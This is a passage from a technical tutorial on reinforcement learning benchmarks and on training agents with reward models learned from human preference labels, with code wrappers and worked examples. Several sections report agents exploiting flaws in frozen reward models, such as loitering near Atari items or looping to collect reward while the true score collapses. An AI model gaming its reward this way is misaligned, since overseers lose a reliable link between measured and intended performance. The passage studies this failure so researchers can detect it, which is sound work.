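| DeepMind Control Suite | 3 to 223 numbers, or camera images | 1 to 38 numbers | 0 to 1, often a product | 1,000 steps | Average return out of 1,000 |
| Meta-World | 39 numbers | 4 numbers | 0 to 10 (V2) | 500 steps | Success rate |

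### Combining scores across tasks

A researcher who tests an algorithm on 57 Atari games needs a way to summarize 57 scores on different scales. The usual method rescales each one so that 0 means random play and 1 means human play:

$$\text{human-normalized score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

In the 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN, the algorithm that made these games a standard test, random play scored 1.7 on Breakout, a human scored 31.8 and DQN scored 401.2. DQN's normalized score is therefore $(401.2 - 1.7)/(31.8 - 1.7)$, or about 13.3. On Pong it is about 1.3. On Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a room full of traps before scoring anything, DQN scored 0. The human was a professional games tester with about two hours of practice on each game, so a normalized score of 1 is well below what the best players achieve.

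Breakout's score of 13.3 would dominate the mean. The median avoids this but ignores how well the agent does on most of the games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended the interquartile mean, which pools the normalized scores from all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

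Suppose eight runs give 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 2.5 and 13.3. The mean is 2.4, the median is 0.9, and the interquartile mean is $(0.4+0.8+1.0+1.3)/4\approx0.88$. If the best run doubles to 26.6, the mean rises to 4.1 and the other two stay the same. If the third run improves from 0.4 to 0.7, the median doesn't change, but the interquartile mean rises to 0.95. The interquartile mean also varies less than the median when researchers repeat an experiment with new random seeds, because it uses half the runs instead of the middle one or two.

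The interquartile mean can hide progress on the hardest games. If an agent learns to score a little on Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier agents scored zero for years, its interquartile mean may not rise, because those runs are still in the bottom quarter, which the metric discards. The individual scores are therefore worth checking too.

The bounded suites need less normalization. Researchers can divide a return in the DeepMind Control Suite by 1,000 and average the results, and success rates in Meta-World are already on a common scale. Returns for Gym's robots have no natural maximum, so researchers have to choose a reference agent. A normalized Hopper score means little unless the paper identifies that agent and gives its return.

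### Where agents stand

Agents have largely solved the easier tasks. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human reference score on all 57 standard Atari games, though it needed tens of billions of frames on the games it learned most slowly. Researchers then tried to reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. The Atari 100k test allows an agent 100,000 decisions, or just under two hours of play, on each of 26 games. In 2023, an agent named BBF reached an interquartile mean score of about 1.05 on this test, slightly above the human reference of 1.

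Some researchers want one algorithm that can handle every task. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and the DeepMind Control Suite, with a single set of settings. *V-Simba* evaluates its agent on 18 medium and hard tasks from the control suite and leaves out the easy ones because they are uninformative. On Meta-World's set of ten tasks, the best method in the 2025 reruns by McLean and colleagues succeeded about 85 percent of the time.

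*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning environments. It describes a shift from high scores in deterministic games to randomly generated levels, open-ended exploration and tasks for language models. It also criticises researchers for often choosing environments because they are popular, not because they suit the research question.

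### Two Hoppers, four algorithms

Choosing a task suite by popularity does little harm if suites are interchangeable. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) uses the Hopper to test whether they are. Its modest requirement is that an algorithm that does well on one environment should also do well on others with a similar objective. In both Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, the Hopper is a one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling over, so it should be one of the easiest tests of this requirement.

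The four chosen algorithms were all originally published with results on the Gym version. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns directly from experience. MBPO and ALM also learn a model of how the environment behaves and use it to improve the policy. DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need") uses no reward and is designed to discover a varied set of skills.

Voelcker and colleagues trained the three reward-based algorithms on the Gym Hopper, the DeepMind Hopper and a modified Gym Hopper whose episodes did not end after a fall. They repeated the runs with 30 random seeds and used each algorithm's published or default settings throughout.

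SAC solved the Gym version but struggled on the DeepMind version. MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC on Gym, yet earned no reward on the DeepMind version. Learning a model would therefore seem helpful, or at least harmless, to a researcher who used only Gym, but harmful to one who used only the DeepMind suite. Voelcker and colleagues contrast this with ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, where the ranking of methods stayed much the same when other researchers collected new test images.

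Early termination keeps the Gym agent from spending most of its training on the ground, but it cannot explain most of the gap. When Voelcker and colleagues tested the modified version without termination, MBPO struggled, but SAC and ALM earned about as much as before. The DeepMind Hopper also differs in its product reward, its random starting pose, and an extra torso joint, which gives it a fourth motor. The experiment did not vary these one at a time, so it does not identify the cause.

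The most striking result came from DIAYN, which trains a set of skills together with a discriminator, a second network that predicts which skill is running from the robot's state. A skill earns reward when the prediction is correct. In the original work on Gym, the Hopper learned a variety of dynamic movements. On the DeepMind version, Voelcker and colleagues trained 20 skills and found that in nearly all the ones they examined, the robot moved into a pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and stayed there. Static poses earn reward because they are easy to tell apart, but in Gym many of them would have ended the episode. Much of DIAYN's apparent ability to find movements therefore came from the environment's rule about falling, which is a warning for anyone who trains agents without the built-in reward.

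The different results may be unsurprising, since the two robots have different observations and actions. Voelcker and colleagues argue that such differences should not matter this much if the benchmark represents a wider class of problems. The comparison may also favour Gym, because researchers had developed and tuned all four algorithms there, but MBPO and ALM still failed after moderate retuning. TD-MPC2, which also learns a model, does well on the DeepMind Hopper, though some other recent algorithms reach at most about 500 of the 1,000 points.

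### What a defender of the suites can reply

The Hopper study compared only one robot, but averaging over a suite of 18 or 57 tasks makes the result much less sensitive to the quirks of any one task. Averaging helps less with design choices shared across a whole suite, such as the DeepMind suite's bounded rewards and fixed episodes, because it leaves them in place. Testing on two suites with different conventions is a better safeguard.

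Some evidence also suggests that algorithms developed on these artificial tasks work elsewhere. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) criticize Gymnasium and MuJoCo for offering unlimited data and harmless exploration, which most real applications lack. They built simulations of practical problems, some using real data, and ran standard algorithms on them. Without special adaptation, PPO controlled the water released from a dam better than four simple rules and was much better at avoiding overflows. It also made more profit than fixed strategies when managing a battery on a small power grid, although its results varied widely. The rules it beat were basic, such as always releasing the maximum amount of water, so these results suggest that PPO is useful outside the suites but don't show that algorithms would rank the same way there.

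Research on learning from human judgements can also control for a task's difficulty by comparing an agent with one that uses the same algorithm and the built-in reward. Whatever makes the DeepMind Hopper hard for SAC then affects both agents. The comparison is informative only if the agent with the built-in reward succeeds. MBPO earns no reward on that Hopper even when trained on the true reward, so a score of zero after training on labels would not show whether the labels were good.

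## Training on a learned reward in place of the built-in one

In the 2017 algorithm of Christiano and colleagues, the reward comes from a neural network, which keeps changing during training as new labels arrive.

### Act, label, fit

The algorithm has three processes that run at the same time. One runs the agent and improves its policy, one collects labels, and one fits the reward model to those labels.

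```
policy       = untrained network
reward_model = three untrained networks
labels       = answers about clips of the untrained policy
fit reward_model to labels            (Atari only)

repeat, with all three processes running at once:

    ACT    run the policy in the environment
           score each step with reward_model
           update the policy to raise the sum of the scores

    LABEL  cut the agent's recent behaviour into clips
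           pick pairs on which the three networks disagree
           ask the labeller which clip is better
           add each answer to labels

    FIT    update reward_model to lower the loss on labels
           send the new reward_model to ACT
```

The agent trains on the latest version of the reward model without waiting for the labeller, and the reward model trains on whatever labels have come in so far. Christiano and colleagues collected the first labels on the random behaviour of an untrained agent. These were a quarter of all labels for the simulated robots and 500 labels for each Atari game. On Atari, they also fitted the reward model to these labels before the agent began to learn, because an agent that starts with a meaningless reward may get permanently stuck in a bad policy.

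Any reinforcement learning algorithm can update the policy, but it has to cope with a reward that changes whenever the reward model does. Christiano and colleagues used A2C for the Atari games and TRPO for the robots. Both are on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's recent actions and then discard that data, so rewards from an outdated model soon disappear. They adjusted only one setting, TRPO's entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, because the algorithm might otherwise explore too little to keep up with a changing reward.

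### Swapping the reward in a wrapper

The `HideReward` wrapper for the Hopper gave the agent a reward of zero. A few more lines make it return the model's prediction instead:

```python
class LearnedReward(gym.Wrapper):
    def __init__(self, env, reward_model):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.reward_model = reward_model

    def reset(self, **kwargs):
        self.obs, info = self.env.reset(**kwargs)
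        return self.obs, info

    def step(self, action):
        next_obs, true_reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        predicted = self.reward_model(self.obs, action)
        self.obs = next_obs
        info["builtin_reward"] = true_reward
        return next_obs, predicted, terminated, truncated, info
```

The swap happens in the last line, where `predicted` takes the place of `true_reward`. The model scores an observation together with the action the agent took in response, but `step` returns the observation that comes after the action, so the wrapper has to remember the previous one. (On Atari, the model of Christiano and colleagues looked at the last four frames and ignored the action.)

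The line before the swap stores the built-in reward in `info`, as `HideReward` did, so a simulated teacher can use it to compare clips. A researcher can also place one `RecordEpisodeStatistics` wrapper inside `LearnedReward` to record the true return, and another outside it, under a different key, to record the predicted return. If the predicted return rises while the true return falls, the agent is exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

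### What each part does

The length of the clips is a compromise. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, while with longer clips, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. They chose roughly the shortest clips for which the time was proportional, which lasted 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds on Atari (25 steps). Longer clips taught the model more per label but less per frame. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same results.

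The reward is the average output of an ensemble of three networks. Each network trains on its own random sample of $n$ labels, drawn with replacement from the full set of $n$, which leaves out about $1/e$, or 37 percent, of the labels. Christiano and colleagues hold back that share for each network to check for overfitting. They adjust a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels.

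Christiano and colleagues normalize each network's output before averaging the outputs. Preference labels don't determine the average reward, and they barely constrain its scale. If a model ranks every pair correctly and the labels contain no errors, doubling its rewards lowers the loss further. The scale therefore depends on how consistent the labels are and how long the model has trained, and has little to do with the task. But it affects learning algorithms. For example, if the rewards double, a fixed entropy bonus has only half as much weight relative to them. To normalize the rewards, they shift them to an average of zero and rescale them to a standard deviation of 1 on the robots and 0.05 on Atari.

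The assumption that labellers answer at random 10 percent of the time changes the predicted probability $\hat P$ to

$$\hat P_e=0.9\,\hat P+0.05$$

as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, write it. A random answer is equally likely to favour either clip, which is why half of the 10 percent goes to each. The 0.88 from the earlier example becomes $0.9\times0.88+0.05\approx0.84$.

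When the model's two sums differ by 10 and the label contradicts the model, the correction reduces the slope of the loss from almost 1 to about 0.0008, so the label has almost no effect on training. The drawback is that when the model is confidently wrong, a correct label has just as little effect. The 10 percent figure may also be slightly too low. It implies that 5 percent of labels are wrong, since half of random answers are correct by chance, but Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates of 5 to 10 percent among their own labellers.

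Labelling takes human time, so Christiano and colleagues try to ask only about informative pairs. They draw ten times as many candidate pairs as they need, use each of the three networks to predict the probability that the labeller will prefer the first clip, and keep the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the networks predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a pair, a preference for either clip will contradict at least one of them. If all three predict 0.5, the variance is zero and the pair is unlikely to reach the labeller, even though the predictions favour neither clip.

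The evidence for choosing queries this way is mixed. Christiano and colleagues report that it made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than random choice on Atari, and since the ensemble also slowed training, they went back to a single network. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), it beat random choice on a four-legged robot, as did a related method that picks the pairs with predictions closest to 0.5. Neither method helped on two easier robots, Walker and Cheetah. A researcher who wants a simpler algorithm could reasonably start by choosing pairs at random.

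The last part is the labelling schedule. After $T$ steps of training, the rate at which the labeller answers is proportional to

$$\frac{c}{T+c}$$

where $c$ is 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. On Atari, the rate has fallen to half after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. Ibarz and colleagues used the same Atari schedule to spread 6,300 labels over 50 million steps, and by this formula half of them arrive in the first 11.6 million. The agent needs a good reward model early on, but it also needs some labels later, when it reaches situations that it has never been in before. For the same reason, the Atari model of Christiano and colleagues trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones carry enough weight.

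Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their method one at a time to find out which ones matter, with a simulated teacher giving the labels. In one of these ablations, the teacher gave each clip's exact total reward instead of a comparison, and the model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a number contains more information than a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues think this is because rewards in those tasks vary widely in size, which makes the numbers hard to fit. On Atari, where they clipped the rewards, neither kind of label was consistently better. The most worrying result came from the ablation in which the teacher gave all the labels at the beginning.

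### Keeping stored experience usable

On-policy algorithms handle a changing reward well, but they use experience inefficiently because they discard each step soon after collecting it. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC and DQN store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each of them many times. Each entry normally contains an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. When the reward comes from a learned model, the stored reward is the model's prediction at the time, and the model may have changed a great deal since.

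Suppose an early reward model gave 0.8 to a robot leaning forward, but later labels showed that this usually ends in a fall, so the current model gives −0.2. If half of the buffer's entries for this situation are old and half are new, the algorithm learns from an average reward of 0.3. This positive average still encourages the robot to lean forward, although the current model penalizes it.

PEBBLE is a training method built on SAC, and it solves this problem by relabelling. After every update of the reward model, it recomputes all the rewards in the buffer:

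```
every K steps:
    ask the labeller about M pairs of clips
    fit reward_model to all labels so far
    for each stored step:
        replace its reward with reward_model(observation, action)
```

Relabelling requires no new labels or environment steps, only another pass through the reward model. Lee and colleagues found that it significantly improved performance on the four-legged robot task when they used 1,400 labels.

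Three years earlier, Ibarz and colleagues had already trained an off-policy agent on Atari with a buffer that contained no rewards. Each time the algorithm drew a batch of stored steps, it computed their rewards with the current reward model, so this agent also never learned from an outdated reward.

PEBBLE also changes how training begins. A random policy mostly produces twitching, and a labeller has little basis for preferring one twitch to another. Before asking for any labels, Lee and colleagues therefore let the agent explore for 10,000 steps with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

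$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s$ among those in the buffer, so the reward is high when the agent is far from anywhere it has been. Exploring this way gives the labeller more varied clips to compare. The steps collected stay useful because relabelling later gives them a reward for the actual task. On the four-legged robot, adding this phase to relabelling sped up learning and improved final performance.

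### Why labels have to keep arriving

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, so its rallies repeated the same sequence of moves indefinitely. An untrained agent misses most balls and rarely scores, so its clips probably show many lost points and few won ones. A reward model trained on these clips captures only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part takes the agent into situations that the labels never covered.

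Ibarz and colleagues reused reward models that had already worked to train new agents. They first trained agents on nine Atari games with labels arriving throughout, then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agents had a finished reward model from the first step, they did not do significantly better than the original agents on any game, and they did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During training on these three games, the return predicted by the model rose sharply while the true score collapsed.

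The reward models' predictions generally matched the game score over long stretches of play but less well over short ones. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploitation to this imprecise timing. For example, a model might predict a reward a few steps before the player picks up an item. An agent could then collect the predicted reward repeatedly by approaching the item without picking it up.

When labels keep arriving, this kind of exploitation corrects itself. Once the agent does it often, it shows up in the clips, the labeller marks it as worse, and the reward model stops rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues also saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose in their ordinary runs, especially when labels contained errors. They found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

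The collapse occurred on three of the nine games, so a frozen reward model does not always fail. Those three are also the hardest to explore, with most clips containing no reward and comparisons often ending in a tie. Many later methods freeze the model because the labels run out. On the Walker, PEBBLE collects up to 140 labels every 20,000 steps, so a budget of 1,400 lasts for about 200,000 steps, and any training after that uses a fixed reward model. *UBP2* (2026) is designed with this limit in mind. Its agent plans its actions to reduce uncertainty while labels are available, then switches to its learned policy once the budget is used up. Freezing late in a run is probably safer than training a new agent on a frozen model, as Ibarz and colleagues did, because an agent that has trained alongside the model mostly visits states that the labels covered, whereas a new agent can reach states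 they did not.

### Demonstrations, ratings and corrections

Ibarz and colleagues found that an agent trained on comparisons alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two of the hardest games, because it never reached anything worth comparing. They had the agent imitate a few episodes by an expert player before it learned from comparisons. In some runs they also created labels automatically by pairing clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. These labels helped on the three games that are hard to explore. Demonstrations can also hold an agent back, as they did on the racing game Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly.

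*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten tasks: six with Gym's MuJoCo robots, one from Meta-World and three driving simulations. A program gave all the feedback. The table shows what each kind consists of, how the program produced it, and how the reward model learned from it.

| Feedback | What the labeller gives | How the program simulates it | How the model learns from it |
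|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip | Sorts the clip's built-in return into one of ten equal ranges | Predicts the score |
| Comparison | The better of two clips | Compares built-in returns and leaves out near ties | Prefers the better clip |
| Demonstration | A clip of good behaviour | Runs an expert agent | Prefers it to a clip of random behaviour |
| Correction | An improved version of a clip | Restarts an expert from the clip's first state and keeps the result if it scores higher | Prefers the new version to the original |
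| Description | A score for a type of situation | Groups similar steps and averages their built-in reward | Predicts the score |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two types of situation | Compares the averages of two groups | Prefers the better type |

Ratings and descriptions use a squared-error loss, and the other four use the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary comparisons. With 10,000 pieces of error-free feedback of each kind, other kinds often matched or beat comparisons. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, though demonstrations did best on Swimmer, a snake-like robot. On three of the ten tasks, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts, but on Swimmer and Ant the agents did considerably worse than those trained on the built-in reward.

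The success of descriptions is less impressive than it looks because the simulated labeller provides the average built-in reward at 10,000 points spread across the task, which nearly reveals the reward function. A person would have to assign numbers to thousands of combinations of joint angles and torques, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect from people.

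The correlation between a learned reward and the built-in one was a poor guide to how well the agent performed. Agents did badly on Ant, where the correlation was high, but came close to the expert's performance on Humanoid, where it was low, particularly for demonstrations.

All these reward models were frozen before the agents began to train. Differences in the clips explain the apparent conflict with the Atari results. Metz and colleagues took their clips from four expert agents at 20 stages of training, so the feedback covered behaviour from clumsy to skilled. To get such clips, they first had to train the experts on the built-in reward, which is impossible when nobody has written one.

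*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the complete set of comparisons narrows down the possible reward functions more than demonstrations or corrections do. A comparison can rank any two trajectories, while a demonstration shows only that one trajectory is at least as good as others from the same starting state, and a correction relates only two trajectories with the same start. A real labeller provides only a small part of the complete set, so the proof is compatible with the finding that 10,000 pieces of some other feedback can be more useful than 10,000 comparisons.

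Combining all six kinds of feedback did not reliably help either. Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models, in one version giving more weight to those with lower uncertainty. On HalfCheetah the combination performed as well as the best single kind, but on Walker2d it did no better than the six kinds did on average when used separately, and sometimes did worse.

### Measuring how strong a preference is

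A comparison does not record how much better one clip is than the other. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a pair of clips with rewards of 10 and 11 gets the same label as a pair with rewards of 10 and 100. The model can learn that the second gap is larger only if the training data also happens to include pairs that connect the two, such as 11 and 50.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, add this information by ranking the comparisons themselves, from the strongest preference to the weakest. The ranking can come from any rough sign of strength, such as how quickly the person answered. Because some people are faster than others, the method ranks answers only within a group, for instance those of a single labeller. It then trains the model so that the gaps between its predicted rewards follow the same order. For two comparisons with predicted gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$, where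 the labeller felt more strongly about the first, the probability of the ranking is

$$P=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

Each 1 stands for an artificial third entry with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. Ranking it last pushes both gaps above zero, so that the model also scores the labeller's preferred clip higher in each pair. With $s_1=2$ and $s_2=0.5$, the probability is about 0.46. If the two values are swapped, it drops to about 0.14, although the model still scores the preferred clip higher in both pairs. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

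Experiments tested the method on three MuJoCo robots and a driving task, with 5,000 comparisons per task. The reward models generally became more accurate and the agents somewhat better, but the differences were often within the margin of error. The simulated teacher also took the strength of each preference directly from the built-in returns, which are more dependable than real signals. On a data set of people's choices between texts, response times did not help, but the level of agreement among four annotators improved the reward model.

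### Using labels alongside the built-in reward

Some methods train the agent on both the built-in reward and human preferences. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, do this without a reward model. They put the policy's log-probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula, so each preference label directly changes how likely the agent is to act as it did in the preferred clip. The same update can include built-in rewards where they exist. When trained on preferences alone in a small grid world, the method beat several that use a reward model and came close to an agent trained on the true reward. The method has no predicted reward for a wrapper to return, so a researcher who wants to test it without the built-in reward only has to hide that reward.

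Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward model and add its output to the built-in reward:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{env}}+\lambda\,\hat r_t^{\text{human}}$$

Nayak and colleagues use a simulated off-road vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The built-in reward covers reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and the human labels are meant to add how people would like the vehicle to drive. For each of 350 pairs of routes, a person chose the better route and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Nayak and colleagues trained the reward model to predict both the choice and the reasons, then froze it.

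With $\lambda=0.2$, the share of runs that reached the goal safely rose from 67.5 to 77.5 percent, and the average route became slightly shorter. The comparison covers only four obstacle layouts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Freezing the model is less risky here than on Atari, because an agent that exploits the model's flaws still loses built-in reward for crashing or missing the goal. But the agent's score no longer shows whether it could have learned the task from labels alone. Comparing it with the score of an agent trained at $\lambda=0$ shows only what the labels added.

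## How episode endings reveal the goal, and how they are removed

The `LearnedReward` wrapper replaces the built-in reward but passes on `terminated` unchanged, so the learning algorithm still receives a signal when an episode ends. In a variable-horizon task, where the agent's actions can end an episode early, the agent can learn the goal from this signal even if the reward model has learned nothing from the labels.

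### A constant reward in CartPole and Mountain Car

Suppose a reward model for CartPole outputs +0.1 for every observation and action, whether the pole is upright or falling. If episodes end when the pole falls, an agent that drops it at step 10 gets a predicted return of 1, and one that balances it for all 500 steps gets 50. The agent therefore has to learn to balance the pole to maximize its predicted return. If every episode lasts 500 steps instead, every policy gets a predicted return of 50, and the agent learns nothing from the reward model.

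In Mountain Car, by contrast, a good agent makes its episodes short. With a constant reward of −0.1 per step, a car that reaches the flag after 110 steps gets −11, and one that never reaches it gets −20 after 200 steps. The agent still has to find the flag by exploring, but after that the constant reward is enough to teach it to get there faster.

| Task and constant reward | Behaviour | Return if episodes can end early | Return if all episodes are equally long |
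|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, +0.1 | Drops the pole at step 10 | 1 | 50 |
| CartPole, +0.1 | Balances for 500 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Mountain Car, −0.1 | Reaches the flag at step 110 | −11 | −20 |
| Mountain Car, −0.1 | Never reaches the flag | −20 | −20 |

Both constants are the built-in reward divided by 10. Because the model only has to get the sign right, the documentation of imitation, a software library for reward and imitation learning, describes these two tasks as solvable by learning a single bit.

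The sign of a constant reward matters because learning algorithms treat everything after termination as worth zero. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of +0.1 on every future step is worth $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$, so an agent that ends the episode by falling loses 10. If the reward is −0.1, the future is worth −10, and the agent gains 10 by falling. The constant can also come from the learning algorithm. SAC adds a bonus for varied actions at every step, and where that bonus is positive, an agent with a reward of zero still gains from longer episodes.

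Preference labels may not reveal even whether the reward should be positive or negative. Two equally long clips of CartPole have the same built-in reward, so an oracle that compares clips by that reward labels every pair a tie. The sign of the fitted reward then depends on the network's random starting weights, and an agent may balance the pole perfectly in one run and drop it at once in the next.

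Informative labels don't remove the problem, because they leave a constant in the reward undetermined. A Hopper reward model might correctly rank fast hopping above slow hopping but give −0.5 for every clumsy step that an untrained agent can manage. If episodes end when the robot falls, the agent's quickest way to raise its return is to fall immediately. Conversely, in the simulated delivery task used in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on a poorly learned reward could keep the episode from ever ending, for a true return of minus infinity. The experimenters applied a discount factor of 0.999, which keeps the return finite but doesn't remove the incentive to avoid ending the episode.

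### Imitation without demonstrations

Researchers first measured this bias in imitation learning. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, trains a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from an expert's demonstration and not from the agent. The agent earns more reward for steps that look like the expert's. Programmers have used several formulas for this reward, and they differ in sign:

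| Reward formula | Sign | Reward at $D=0.5$ | Reward at $D=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | Never negative | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| $\log D$ | Never positive | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | Either | 0 | −2.20 |

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested the first formula on the Hopper with an untrained discriminator. The discriminator output 0.5 at every step, so the agent received a constant reward of 0.69 and no information from demonstrations. The agent still reached a return of around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's and higher than that of an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode also earns about 1,000, so the agent may have learned little more than to stay upright.

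The same formula works badly when the agent should finish quickly. In a three-state example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Suppose the agent instead steps back from the second state to the first once before going on to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of 0 for the step back, 0.69 for each step from the first state to the second, and 1.10 for the step to the goal. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total discounted reward is about 2.44 for the detour and only 1.78 for the expert's route. The agent therefore gets more reward for looping, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as a move the expert wouldn't make.

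They found the same problem with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. An agent trained with the first formula failed completely, despite having 600 human demonstrations.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and concludes that formulas that can give both positive and negative rewards are unbiased. Kostrikov and colleagues had found, however, that even the third formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training, because the discriminator easily recognizes the untrained agent. As a result, agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

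They fix this by learning a reward for what happens after an episode ends. They add an absorbing state, an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. If the expert's episodes never end early, the discriminator learns to give the absorbing state a low reward. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned its task. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the fix turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires a wrapper to add the extra state.

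The correction makes the comparison between algorithms fairer, but it does not hide the goal. According to the documentation of imitation, the episode ending still carries the same information, and the correction only lets every algorithm exploit it equally well.

### EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two versions of the three-state example in its set of tasks that check learning algorithms for specific faults. The agent starts in the first state, and every action takes it to the second. From there it can go back or move to the third state, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 10 steps. In EarlyTerm+, every step gives a reward of +1, so the agent should keep moving between the first two states. In EarlyTerm−, every step gives a reward of −1, so the agent should move to the third state as soon as it can, for a return of −2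 instead of −10.

They trained each algorithm for 500,000 steps with 15 random seeds and scored it on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible. Three programs that all implement GAIL gave opposite results:

| Program | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL from the imitation library | Expert level | Worse than random |
| GAIL from Stable Baselines | Expert level | Worse than random |
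| GAIL from Justin Fu's inverse reinforcement learning code | Worse than random | Expert level |
| Preference learning (the 2017 method) | From random to expert level, depending on the run | From random to expert level, depending on the run |

A researcher who compared the three GAIL programs only on CartPole could conclude that Fu's was broken, and one who used only Mountain Car could conclude the reverse. Both rankings would reflect the sign of a formula, not how well each program learns from an expert.

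According to Freire and colleagues, the preference learner's results are erratic because, as in CartPole, all its clips tie, so the reward model keeps its random initial values.

### Replacing the ending with something the agent must learn

The easiest solution is to choose tasks whose episodes already have a fixed length, such as HalfCheetah, Pendulum and most of those in the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. For other tasks, researchers have to change the environment.

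For Gym's robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues removed the rules that end an episode when, for example, the robot falls, and instead added a penalty for leaving the permitted range. The penalty is part of the withheld reward, so the agent can learn about it only through labels. When a simulated teacher compares a clip of a fallen robot with one of an upright robot, the penalty counts against the fallen robot. Setting `terminate_when_unhealthy` to false on Gymnasium's Hopper-v5 has a similar effect, because the episode continues after a fall but the robot loses its bonus of 1 on every step it spends outside the healthy range.

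An Atari game has to restart once the player has lost all their lives. Christiano and colleagues let it restart but did not tell the agent that a life or a game had ended. The learning algorithm therefore treats all the games as one continuous episode, and the value of the last screen of one game includes the rewards of the next. Their simulated teacher subtracted a penalty at the end of each game except in Pong, probably because a game of Pong ends when either side reaches 21 points, so a penalty would also punish winning.

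The seals package provides two general wrappers for the same purpose. `AutoResetWrapper` restarts the environment and hides the ending, as in the Atari experiments. In Gymnasium's current interface, its default behaviour amounts to this:

```python
class HideEndings(gym.Wrapper):
    def step(self, action):
        obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        if terminated or truncated:
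            info["terminal_observation"] = obs
            obs, _ = self.env.reset()
        return obs, reward, False, False, info
```

When the wrapper restarts an episode of CartPole, the agent sees a leaning pole and, one step later, an upright one. By default, the wrapper hides the old episode's last observation from the agent and keeps a copy in `info`. A reward model may need that observation, since it could be the only one that shows the failure. With another setting, the wrapper returns the last observation and restarts on the following step. On that step, it ignores the agent's action and gives a fixed reward, normally 0. This extra step means the agent's step count no longer matches the environment's.

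`AbsorbAfterDoneWrapper` suits tasks like Mountain Car, where an episode ends when the agent succeeds. When the car reaches the flag, the wrapper stops running the simulation, ignores all further actions and keeps returning the final observation with a fixed reward, again 0 by default. Neither wrapper reports the end of an episode, so a researcher has to put a `TimeLimit` around whichever one is used to stop every episode at, say, 200 steps.

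In the wrapped Mountain Car, the labels can convey the goal. A 25-step clip of the car on its way to the flag has a total built-in reward of −25, while a clip of it resting at the flag has a total of 0, so an oracle prefers the second. In the original task, nearly every pair of clips would tie.

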